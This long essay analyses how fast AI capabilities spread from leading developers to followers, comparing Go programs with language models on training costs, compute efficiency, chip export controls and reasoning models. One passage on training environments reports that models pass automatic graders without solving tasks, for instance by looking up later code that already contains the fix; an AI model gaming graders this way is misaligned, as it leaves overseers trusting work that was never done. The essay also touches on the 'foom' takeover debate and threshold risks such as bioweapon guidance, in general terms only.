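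Developers now also train models in *environments*, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and an automatic grader. An environment might be a copy of a shopping website or a folder of code with a bug in it. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI, a research organisation, in early 2026. Several put the price of a task at roughly \$200 to \$2,000. The copied websites cost about \$20,000 each, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them.

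At those prices, 10,000 tasks would cost between \$2 million and \$20 million. That is more than Leela Zero's volunteers could have paid, but a well-funded company could afford it, and the sum would be small compared with the cost of the chips. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than \$1 billion on environments over a year, while OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026 was around \$19 billion.

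Quality may be a bigger barrier than money to making training tasks for language models. Models find ways to pass the graders without solving the task, for instance by looking up later versions of the code that already contain the fix, and preventing this takes many rounds of revision. Several interviewees said the hardest part was making more tasks without lowering their quality. Each task needs someone who knows the subject and someone else to check the work. By contrast, volunteers could help Leela Zero just by leaving a home computer running, because a legal game with a correct score is usable wherever it was played.

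Whether all this keeps followers out depends on who owns the results. A leader can build environments in-house to keep its plans private, or pay four to five times the usual price for exclusive rights. A company with a popular product can turn its users' activity into training tasks, which a newcomer can't do. But SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments, and a seller without an exclusive contract can offer the same environment to several developers, so a follower with money could buy much of what the leader uses. The data barrier therefore probably delays amateurs and small companies more than large rivals. The Go record is likely to be most misleading about how soon a small group could train its own model.

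### Mathematics and code

The best reply to this argument is that other tasks also have exact scores. A program can check a mathematics answer against the known solution, or run code to see whether it passes its tests. Researchers call such scores *verifiable rewards*. If language models can gain important abilities mainly from verifiable rewards, followers need far less human judgment than the contrast with Go suggests. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning on roughly 80,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and another company could assemble a collection of that size without much trouble.

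The resemblance to Go is only partial. A Go program never runs out of new positions, but someone has to find or write each mathematics problem and its answer. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check. Some of its training examples came from programming sites that did not publish their tests, so it had an earlier model write new ones and then checked these against solutions already known to be right or wrong. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a program can pass every test and still be badly designed.

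These are differences of degree, however, and they suggest a forecast. If exact scores made Go easy to copy, then skill at mathematics and programming should spread between developers about as fast as skill at Go did, while abilities that depend on taste or long practical work should spread more slowly. The first reasoning models learned largely from checkable answers, so they can be used to test the first half of this forecast.

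## The case that old capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

People can agree that AI abilities spread quickly and still disagree about whether the company that had them first loses its lead. Suppose a free language model can do everything in 2026 that the best model could do in 2024. The leading company has lost its advantage if it made no progress in those two years, but if it kept improving, it still sells something nobody else has. Those who expect the leaders to stay ahead think that any fixed level of ability becomes cheap and common, while the developers with the most computing power keep reaching new levels first.

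### What happens when training gets ten times cheaper

The reasoning comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper because chips do more arithmetic per dollar and better algorithms need less arithmetic. An image classifier that cost over \$1,000 to train in 2017, for example, cost \$5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance $p$ as

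$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

where $i$ is the money spent on computing, $f_h$ converts money into arithmetic, and $f_a$ converts arithmetic into performance. Both functions improve over time. The *access effect* is that more developers can then afford a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that a developer with a fixed budget can reach a higher level.

Suppose one laboratory has \$1 billion to spend on a training run and another has \$10 million. We assume for simplicity that each tenfold increase in useful computing raises a model by one level, and that \$10 million initially buys a level 1 model.

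| | \$10 million laboratory | \$1 billion laboratory | Price of a level 3 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Level 1 | Level 3 | \$1 billion |
| Training is 10 times cheaper | Level 2 | Level 4 | \$100 million |
| Training is 100 times cheaper | Level 3 | Level 5 | \$10 million |

By the last row the small laboratory has everything the large one had at the start, and it is still two levels behind.

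The table assumes that budgets stay fixed and that both laboratories benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. Pilz and colleagues think the leaders have an advantage in both respects, since the largest developers have raised their spending much faster than others and may keep their discoveries private. If the large laboratory were spending \$10 billion by the last row, it would be at level 6. The small laboratory can skip the wait if a leader releases its model's parameters.

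The length of the wait depends on how fast costs fall. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024) assumes that chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years and that better algorithms halve the computing needed every 8.4 months. Together, these make training about 3.7 times cheaper each year, or ten times cheaper in 21 months. At that rate, the small laboratory would reach level 3 after about three and a half years.

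Scharre used the same rates to project that training a model as good as GPT-4, which cost \$50 million in 2022, would cost \$4 million in 2024 and \$250,000 in 2026. Over the same period, the cost of a frontier training run would rise to \$1.5 billion. Scharre therefore expected a handful of companies to be at the frontier while capabilities spread rapidly among the developers behind them. Even developers cut off from new chips by export controls would be only two or three years behind, as long as algorithmic advances remained widely available.

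The lag also depends on spending. Scharre's projection starts with frontier spending doubling every 9.7 months. If the large laboratory's spending grows at that rate while the small one's stays at \$10 million, the small laboratory takes about eight months longer to match each year's frontier model than it took to match the previous year's. To keep its lag steady, a follower must therefore raise its own spending about as fast as the leader does, or save money in ways the leader can't.

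In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A rule about the most powerful current models may apply to only a few companies for years, but a rule meant to stop one ability from spreading has to cover more developers every year. Toner thinks the second kind is the wrong approach over anything longer than a couple of years.

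### Can followers make up for having less computing?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether followers might find their own ways to train with less computing. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. To close a gap like that, a follower needs savings the leader doesn't share. If both learn to train with half the computing, the gap is still more than tenfold.

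Followers may invent better methods. Having less computing pushes them to be efficient, and they lose less money when a risky training run fails, because their runs are smaller. But researchers need a lot of computing to test ideas, and some inventions save more computing at larger scale. Leaders can also pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice what DeepSeek pays, even after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI thinks the companies with more computing probably innovate faster.

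When a follower does find an improvement, the leader can use it too. Just Security, a law and policy publication, argued that American companies could apply the efficiency gains in DeepSeek's models to clusters of tens of thousands of advanced chips and go further than DeepSeek could.

Followers can also copy the leaders' methods, as they did very successfully in Go. Epoch AI doubts that this closes a tenfold gap, partly because ideas and researchers move in both directions. A follower that understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept working. MiniMax and Zhipu also still use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs, so even with copying, they have still had to find out what works.

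Distillation looked like the followers' best option, and Epoch AI guessed that it shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it. At Scharre's rates, a tenfold gap means a lag of 21 months. If distillation cut the gap to threefold, the lag would be about 10 months, shorter than the year Tencent took to win a major tournament after AlphaGo's match. The leaders could stay ahead even if followers reached each level faster than followers did in Go.

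Epoch AI's conclusion is tentative, and a large algorithmic breakthrough could upset it. It also applies to a tenfold gap, which Chinese companies could narrow by renting or smuggling chips, or eventually by making enough of their own. Still, DeepSeek has described a similar pattern. In a December 2025 paper quoted on a Tufts University page, the company wrote that closed models were improving "at a significantly steeper rate" than open ones, and said this was partly because it used less training compute. DeepSeek was launching its own open model, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate its rivals' progress.

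### Why Go hides the leader's advantage

Pilz and colleagues describe one exception to their argument, the performance ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement has hardly mattered since. Once the leader gets near such a ceiling, cheaper training barely improves its performance, and everyone else catches up.

Go has no such ceiling on strength that anyone has reached, but it has one on usefulness. Suppose the best human has an Elo rating of 3,600, a follower's program 4,600 and the leader's program 5,200. The chance that player $i$ beats player $j$ is

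$$\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}, \qquad \gamma = 10^{\text{Elo}/400}$$

The follower's program beats the human in about 9,970 games out of 10,000, and the leader's program in 9,999. Someone who wants an unbeatable opponent would not notice the difference. But if the two programs played each other, the leader's would win 97% of the games. A test against humans therefore makes the follower seem to have caught up when it is still far behind.

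DeepMind also stopped competing at Go. On 27 May 2017, Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that the event where AlphaGo had just beaten Ke Jie would be its last, calling it "the highest possible pinnacle for AlphaGo as a competitive program". The team would move on to general algorithms that might help with new medicines, energy use and materials. They promised one more paper on AlphaGo and hoped other developers would use it to build strong programs. A company whose income depended on having the best Go program would hardly have done this.

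AlphaGo did get stronger after that. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, the version DeepMind described in October 2017 could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, a lead of about 360 Elo points. But DeepMind had no more matches to win, so Facebook and Wu could spend years on their programs without facing a stronger AlphaGo.

The 14 months between the Lee Sedol match and AlphaGo's retirement are probably the best comparison with language models, because DeepMind was still trying to improve its competitive program. Tencent's Fine Art caught up with the best humans in that time, but AlphaGo Master was already far stronger. The access and performance effects predict this pattern, though this is one short episode with one serious follower.

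Leading language-model developers have much less reason to stop improving their models, because a customer whose model can reliably do an hour of programming will usually pay for one that can do a day's work.

### Do language models have a ceiling too?

If the returns to computing shrink fast enough, the leaders' advantage could fade even though they never stop. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will happen. They start from an estimated relationship between the arithmetic operations used in training, $C$, and a model's average error in predicting text, $L$:

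$$L = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

If a dollar buys about $10^{17}$ operations, the \$10 million laboratory would have an error of 1.90 and the \$1 billion laboratory 1.80. If training becomes ten times cheaper, the errors fall to 1.84 and 1.77, and the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07. Each further tenfold fall in cost removes 30% of the remaining gap, even though one laboratory still spends a hundred times as much as the other.

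Gundlach and colleagues also consider a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold each year while the follower's stays fixed. The gap then widens before it narrows, and under their formula it is widest a little over three years after the two had equal budgets, or about ten years after with an older estimate of the returns to computing. So even if they are right, the leaders could stay well ahead for a long time before the gap narrows. They also make an exception for competitive settings, where a small difference in skill can decide who wins, and are unsure whether their argument holds for models trained by reinforcement learning instead of by imitating human text.

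How much a difference of 0.07 in prediction error matters is hard to know. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that all three worked on, shows that the answer depends on what one measures. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right, the gap between leader and follower eventually shrinks to nothing. On a smoothly growing measure without a limit, the gap shrinks to nothing only if the score grows more slowly than $\log \log C$, which is extremely slow. The levels in the table above grow with $\log C$, so on that scale the follower never catches up.

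Suppose a programming task takes many steps and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The leader's model makes a mistake on one step in 1,000, and the follower's on one in 100. Later, both models make mistakes a tenth as often.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 10-step task, before | 99.0% | 90.4% |
| Success on a 10-step task, after | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Longest task with a 50% chance of success, before | 693 steps | 69 steps |
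| Longest task with a 50% chance of success, after | 6,931 steps | 693 steps |

A customer with short tasks would see the follower catching up, while a customer who wants to hand over whole projects would see the same model falling further behind the leader. Superhuman Go is like the short tasks, because a program can't beat humans more than 100% of the time. Much of what people hope to get from language models seems more like the whole projects, which is a good reason to expect the leaders' advantage to last longer than DeepMind's did in Go.

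### How far ahead one project can get

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing about whether a single AI project could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". In October 2017, both used AlphaGo Zero as evidence in that argument.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence for the side that expected one leader to pull far ahead. He understood Hanson to predict that no laboratory would get far ahead of the others, because applying AI to a new field takes accumulated human knowledge and many components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero was a simple design from one laboratory, and it played better after discarding centuries of human Go knowledge. Yudkowsky argued that if nobody else could build it, the reason was Google's special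 chips, DeepMind's unusual expertise, or both. In two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to being so strong that DeepMind was "not really bothering any more".

Hanson replied that a simple design can matter a lot for a simple tool, but software that does many different jobs usually needs complicated combinations of tools, and managing that complexity is most of the work. He was asking whether one system could outdo everyone else across tasks as varied as those in the world economy, and he thought one more good tool, even an impressive one, was little evidence about that.

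Other developers could build such a program too, as Facebook showed within seven months. That counts against using AlphaGo Zero as an example of a lasting lead, but only weakly, because DeepMind had published its method and stopped competing. It doesn't affect Yudkowsky's observation about the speed of progress. Yudkowsky took the fact that DeepMind had stopped competing as a sign of how far ahead it was, but stopping also made DeepMind easier to catch.

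Language models are a better test because they do many kinds of work. They learn much of it with one fairly simple method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But several companies have comparable models, so no single project seems to have left the others behind. In comments on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo applied the same reasoning to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. About a year later, he judged that it had been a year or two ahead of everyone else. This was one person's rough estimate, but a year or two is a normal commercial lead.

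A runaway lead could still develop if AI speeds up AI research. Leaders can run more copies of the best models on their own research problems, so Epoch AI thinks their advantage could grow even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. In April 2026 it judged that the effect was noticeable at most, but expected that to change within a few years. Go programs had no comparable effect, because a stronger program helps developers design the next one only by supplying better practice games.

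### When a few months' lead is enough

A developer can stay permanently behind the leader and still gain a dangerous ability. Fogelson and colleagues give examples of dangerous abilities that work like thresholds, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Once a model can do this reliably, a better model adds comparatively little danger. If a careless developer reaches that level eight months after the leader, the danger is delayed by eight months, but the leader's newer model doesn't remove it. Someone worried about such abilities would care much more about the access effect than about who is ahead.

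Defenders of the leaders' advantage can reply that many uses of AI are contests. Pilz and colleagues mention financial trading and lawsuits, where being slightly better than the opponent can be worth a lot. Computer security is partly a contest too. If the leader's model can find a software flaw eight months before anyone else's, the leader has eight months to help repair it before attackers can find it the same way. Even when the models are nearly equal, a company with far more chips can run many more copies to look for flaws.

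This reply works only if defenders can use the time, which requires access to the leader's model, permission to work on the systems at risk, and a problem that has a solution. Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may not offer a solution, because even a very good model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design. A lead of a few months could therefore be very valuable in software security but do little to prevent a biological attack.

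## What it cost to match AlphaGo Zero and what it costs to match a frontier language model

Low training costs do not explain the quick spread of superhuman Go programs well. Facebook spent the equivalent of more than a million dollars on one and gave it away before a small team could afford to train its own. If cost does determine how fast a capability spreads, language models should spread more slowly, because they cost far more to train. That comparison also depends on which costs are counted, since the final training run is only part of the total.

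### What the Go runs cost

DeepMind did not publish how many chips it used to generate AlphaGo Zero's games, and Tian and colleagues call the total cost unknown. Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, worked out the figure of 1,700 years for repeating the run on ordinary hardware by timing the network on a home graphics card. The 1,600 network evaluations behind one move took the card 9.3 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds on DeepMind's hardware. At about 200 moves a game, the 29 million games of the 40-day run would keep one card busy for

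$$29{,}000{,}000 \times 200 \times 9.3 \text{ seconds} \approx 1{,}700 \text{ years}$$

At 0.4 seconds per move instead of 9.3, one machine would need 73 years to play AlphaGo Zero's training games, so DeepMind must have run about 670 machines at once to finish in 40 days.

Pascutto later worked with an estimate of more than 1,500 TPUs, Google's own AI chips. At \$2 per chip per hour, the rate DeepSeek later used to price its own training, running 1,500 TPUs for 40 days would cost \$2.9 million. Using the same rate for every chip ignores differences between chips, but it puts all the runs on one scale. Pascutto also mentioned a \$25 million figure from Demis Hassabis, though it isn't clear what that covered.

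The later runs are better documented. Wu puts AlphaZero's Go training at about 41 TPU-years, or \$720,000 at \$2 an hour. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 of Nvidia's V100 data-centre GPUs and took its final network from 13 or 14 days into the run, which is about 74 GPU-years, or \$1.3 million at the same rate. KataGo's main run used about 27 V100s for 19 days, which is 1.4 GPU-years, or \$25,000.

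Chip-hours are a poor way to compare chips of different ages, so it helps to count the arithmetic too. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, measured about $3.3 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP for one evaluation of a KataGo network with 40 blocks of layers, the same depth and width as AlphaGo Zero's largest. The 40-day run therefore took roughly

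$$29{,}000{,}000 \times 200 \times 1{,}600 \times 3.3 \times 10^{10} \approx 3 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

The same method gives about $7 \times 10^{22}$ for ELF OpenGo. Wu found that KataGo needed about a fiftieth of ELF's computation, which implies $1.5 \times 10^{21}$. All three figures are rough, mainly because the average length of a game is a guess.

So Facebook matched DeepMind's smaller network when doing so still cost over a million dollars. No hobbyist could have paid that, but for Facebook it was a minor research expense. Low cost explains why Wu could train a superhuman program, but it does much less to explain why the public already had one.

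Go training was also easy to divide up. ELF OpenGo used 2,000 GPUs to play games and only eight to train the network on those games. Each of the 2,000 needed a copy of the network and sent back finished games, so they hardly had to communicate. This is why Leela Zero's volunteers could help from home. The 2,048 GPUs that trained DeepSeek's V3 language model, by contrast, exchanged intermediate results throughout training, which requires fast connections between them. Thousands of scattered home computers are much less useful for this kind of training, at least with ordinary methods.

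### Where KataGo's saving came from

Wu got much of the fiftyfold saving by having the network learn more from each game. The clearest example is how long the program searches before each move. A search as long as AlphaGo Zero's helps the network learn which moves to suggest, but it is wasteful for learning to judge who is winning, because a game gives only one result however long the searches are.

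KataGo therefore searched thoroughly on a random quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest. For most of the run, the thorough searches used up to 1,000 simulations and the quick ones up to 200, for an average limit of 400 a move, a quarter of DeepMind's 1,600. KataGo trained only on the positions it had searched thoroughly, and used the quick searches to finish games sooner. When Wu trained it for two days without this method, reaching the same strength took 1.37 times as long.

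Another KataGo method changes how the search explores moves. Programs of this kind add random noise to the network's move probabilities so that the search sometimes tries moves it would otherwise ignore. A good move can still look bad at first, so KataGo gives each move it tries a minimum number of simulations. It then subtracts these required simulations unless the move turned out well, so that the network doesn't learn to suggest bad moves merely because the search had to try them. Without this method, training took 1.25 times as long.

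The network's design mattered more. Most of its layers look at small neighbourhoods of the board, so information takes many layers to cross from one corner to another. Wu added layers that calculate averages and maximums over the whole board and pass them back to every point, which saved a factor of 1.60. Predicting the opponent's next reply saved 1.30. Predicting the final score and who would own each point saved 1.65, and feeding the network a few facts about Go, such as whether a common capturing sequence works, saved 1.55. Multiplying all of these gives

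$$1.37 \times 1.25 \times 1.60 \times 1.30 \times 1.65 \times 1.55 \approx 9.1$$

That is well short of 50. Wu suspects that several of the methods help more later in training than a two-day test can show, and attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in software and hardware. Two other differences probably contributed. Facebook trained a 20-block network from the start, whereas KataGo began with 6 blocks and reached 20 after seven and a half days. Wang and colleagues measured that the smallest network needs 24 times less compute to evaluate than the 20-block one. Wu also compared the mixture of long and short searches with fixed searches of at most 600 simulations, so the 9.1 does not include any compute KataGo saved by not using 1,600 simulations.

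The saving was largest at low levels of play. Wu, writing for Jane Street about a shorter run in early 2019, estimated an improvement of almost 100-fold over Leela Zero for some early parts of training, but only about fivefold by the time the program reached strong professional level. A follower who finds the early stages surprisingly cheap may therefore badly underestimate the cost of the last ones.

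### The strongest Go network became more expensive

KataGo's developers kept training it after it passed ELF OpenGo. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest well-tested KataGo network at the time of their experiments took at least 15,881 V100-days to train, compared with 513 for the 19-day run. That is 31 times as much, or \$760,000 at \$2 an hour, although volunteers supplied much of the computing.

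The estimate starts from 6,730 V100-days of documented training on private hardware and assumes that each position the volunteers added later took at least as much compute to generate. This seems reasonable because the volunteers used larger networks and longer searches, but the estimate could be too high if the later searches more often reused stored evaluations.

The extra training made the program much stronger. By Wang and colleagues' rough ratings, the later network with 512 simulations a move is about 940 Elo points stronger than the original with 1,600. Matching ELF OpenGo now took a fiftieth of the computation, but training the best public Go program took about 43 GPU-years, more than half of what Facebook had used. So the performance effect appeared in Go too, once somebody wanted to keep improving the programs.

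### GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-2

The cost of a language model varies widely depending on what is counted. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that GPT-4's final run cost \$40 million, counting electricity and the value the hardware lost while in use. Estimates based on public rental prices were about twice as high on average across the models they studied. Buying GPT-4's hardware would have cost \$800 million, because the buyer pays for the whole cluster even if one run uses it for only a few months.

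DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and judged it comparable to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the final run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 GPUs, which comes to \$5.576 million at \$2 an hour. A common rule estimates training compute as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. For V3 these are 37 billion and 14.8 trillion, so $C$ is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gets $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ from a more detailed formula and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Some people doubted DeepSeek's figures, and this calculation makes the reported time plausible. It starts from DeepSeek's own description of the model, though, so it can't show that the description is accurate.

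V3 is cheap partly because it is a *mixture of experts*, a network that uses only a few of its many parts for each token. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, while Meta's Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Llama needed 30.84 million hours on the better H100 chip, 11 times as many hours as V3, for comparable or worse performance. Llama also uses about 11 times as many parameters at a time, so this design choice could account for most of the difference.

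V3 appeared 21 months after GPT-4, and its final run cost about a seventh as much, or a fourteenth at rental prices. In Go, Wu reported matching Facebook's final network with a fiftieth of the computation, also 21 months after Facebook released it. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so the cost of matching GPT-4 had fallen further, but the fall was probably still steeper in Go.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took only about ten times as many FLOP as AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run seven years earlier, a smaller gap than the sizes of the models would suggest. By that measure, AlphaGo Zero was a very large project for its time, but other companies still copied it.

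GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, offers a longer record of what happens to the price of a fixed level of performance. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, worked out the original cost from 32 TPUs running for a week at \$8 an hour each, or about \$43,000. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's report of beating GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after three hours on eight H100s, for about \$73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The hourly price of a chip fell only from \$8 to about \$3, so nearly all of the saving came from using fewer chip-hours: 24 instead of 5,376. (The \$8 price also shows how uncertain the Go figures are. It would raise the cost of AlphaZero's run from \$720,000 to \$2.9 million.)

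If the cost of matching GPT-4's \$40 million training run also fell 2.5-fold a year, it would take eight years to reach KataGo's \$25,000. At the 3.7-fold rate in Scharre's projection, it would take five and a half. Both rates are extrapolations, and GPT-2's may overstate how fast costs fall for language models in general, because programmers have worked hard to speed up that small model. For a small team to train its own GPT-4 within three to five years, as in Go, costs would have to fall faster than either rate.

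Reasoning models appear to have followed a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that training took $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, and $4 \times 10^{25}$ for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 followed. Epoch acknowledges that the o1 estimate is speculative. It assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that later training, including reinforcement learning, added relatively little compute.

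### The largest runs of 2026

The leading American companies do not publish the compute or cost of their largest training runs, so the best guide is the trend in estimated costs. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about \$1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expected a run to cost close to that in 2024.

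scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, passes on a rumour that Anthropic's Mythos has 10 trillion parameters and adds that several other American companies are working on models of that size. A parameter count, even a correct one, doesn't determine the cost without the number of parameters in use and the amount of training text.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026 but did not disclose the chips, tokens or GPU-hours behind the main training run, according to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. NVIDIA also lists the amount of training text as undisclosed. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion for each token. If Moonshot trained it on 15 to 30 trillion tokens, the $6ND$ rule gives between $0.9$ and $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. At V3's price per operation, that much compute would cost \$16 million to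 \$31 million.

The token count is a guess, but the result suggests that a very strong open-weight model may cost tens of millions of dollars to train, not a billion. That would not have been enough to match the leaders, however, as Moonshot acknowledges in its announcement on the Kimi site that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Moonshot also reports that changes to the model's design and training improved its use of compute about 2.5-fold over its predecessor, K2.

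### The experiments before the final run

DeepSeek's \$5.6 million excludes earlier research and test runs, as the company acknowledged when it published the figure. It also excludes salaries. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a model's total compute, including experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. They estimate that the hardware for all of GPT-4's development cost \$90 million. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of total development costs for the four models they examined.

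Applying the multiplier to V3 gives a computing cost of \$7 million to \$22 million. The true figure could be higher, because the multiplier is based on older models such as GPT-3, and by 2026, according to Epoch AI, experiments made up most of AI companies' compute spending.

Developers trying to match AlphaGo Zero also had to experiment. To measure the effects of KataGo's methods, Wu ran ten shorter training runs of about two days each. If each used as many GPUs as the main run, together they took about 540 V100-days, slightly more than the main run's 513. Jang also later spent more on exploration than on his final run.

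So the headline figure understates the cost in both fields, perhaps by a similar factor. But Wu's employer could help with a second \$25,000, while doubling the cost of a frontier language model can add hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can risk on a project that may fail.

### What it takes to run the result

A trained Go network can run on almost any computer. AlphaGo Zero's larger network needed about 2 GB of memory on Pascutto's home graphics card. Each of its blocks has two main layers, each with $3 \times 3 \times 256 \times 256$ parameters, so its 40 blocks have about 47 million parameters. The 20-block networks of ELF OpenGo and the first KataGo have about 24 million.

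K3 has more than 100,000 times as many parameters as a 20-block Go network. Stored at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 TB. The model uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time, but these change from token to token, so all 896 have to be in fast memory. 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, reports official advice to use at least 64 AI chips, which would cost about 17 million yuan (roughly \$2.4 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts. Eight chips of the kind with the most memory can hold the model, so 64 is better understood as advice for serving many users than as a strict minimum, though even eight are far beyond a household budget.

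Most people will therefore pay a company to run K3 for them. Moonshot charges \$15 per million tokens of output, so the \$2.4 million price of the 64 chips would buy 160 billion tokens. 快刀青衣 expects a small or medium-sized business to spend between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of yuan a month. At 30,000 yuan a month, a business would take 47 years to spend as much as the chips cost.

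The table compares the two fields. The Go prices assume \$2 per chip-hour, and the Go FLOP figures are the rough estimates worked out from games and network size. All costs are for final runs.

| System | Training FLOP | Cost of final run | Parameters | Hardware to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run (2017) | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | \$3 million or more | 47 million | One home graphics card |
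| ELF OpenGo, final network (2019) | $7 \times 10^{22}$ | \$1.3 million | 24 million | One graphics card |
| KataGo, 19-day run (2020 paper) | $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ | \$25,000 | 24 million | One graphics card |
| KataGo, later network (2023 paper) | About $4.5 \times 10^{22}$ | \$760,000 or more | 47 million | One graphics card |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Undisclosed | \$43,000; \$73 to match in 2026 | 1.5 billion | One graphics card |
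| GPT-4 (2023) | Undisclosed | \$40 million | 1.8 trillion (reported) | Available only as a service |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | \$5.6 million | 671 billion, 37 billion in use | About nine 80 GB chips at one byte per parameter |
| OpenAI o1 (2024) | $4 \times 10^{25}$ (speculative) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Available only as a service |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Undisclosed; perhaps $1$–$2 \times 10^{25}$ | Undisclosed; perhaps \$16–31 million | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion in use | 64 chips advised, about \$2.4 million |

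The last column shows that releasing a model's weights no longer puts the strongest public system within everyone's reach, as it did in Go. The training costs alone don't show this difference. When Facebook released ELF OpenGo, a student with a gaming computer got the same program as a large company. When Moonshot released K3, cloud companies and other organisations with data centres could run it themselves, while everyone else could choose which supplier to use it through. Individuals can still run smaller models at home. Willison, for instance, wrote in November 2026 about using a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a laptop.

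### Chip export controls

Teams that followed DeepMind in Go could buy any chips they could afford, except Google's TPUs, which were not for sale. Facebook showed that Nvidia's GPUs were good enough, and Tencent faced no American ban on AI chips when it was building Fine Art. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) dates the controls on chip-making equipment for China to 2019 and those on AI chips to 2022. The American government tightened the chip controls in each of the next three years. In January 2025 it also announced limits on exports to most other countries, but the next administration withdrew them.

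A follower can't always overcome these controls with money, as it could a high price. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Its engineers successfully worked around the slower connections by scheduling the work so that the chips kept calculating while data was in transit. Facebook's Go team never had to solve that problem.

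CNAS thinks governments can control chips more easily than ideas, because chips are physical and come from a narrow supply chain. It expected chip controls to widen the gap between American and Chinese AI, but acknowledged that smuggling was eroding the American lead. Training runs so far suggest that the controls limit the largest projects more than they stop followers altogether. DeepSeek completed V3's main training stage in less than two months with only 2,048 H800 chips.

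K3 may have needed three to six times as many chip-hours, if the guess about its training text is right and Moonshot's chips were as productive as DeepSeek's. A cluster of 5,000 H800s could supply those chip-hours in two to four months. 腾讯科技 infers that Moonshot has thousands of chips of that generation but probably no large installation of Nvidia's newer linked systems.

A developer in that position can still train a strong model, but has fewer chips left for experiments and for serving customers. Chip controls so give the leaders in language models a protection that DeepMind never had in Go, though the access effect weakens that protection over time.

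## Whether reasoning models spread the way Go self-play did, from o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Chinese developers matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within about four months, despite chip controls and high training costs. A *reasoning model* is a language model that has learned to write out its working at length before it answers. DeepSeek trained its version to do this largely on problems whose answers a program can check. Those checkable answers make reasoning models the closest parallel to Go among language models, and a test of whether skills with exact scores spread about as fast as Go play did.

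### What OpenAI revealed about o1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It also published scores for o1, a stronger model that it was still preparing for release. With one attempt per problem on the 2024 AIME, an exam for top US high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems, o1-preview 44.6% and o1 74.4%.

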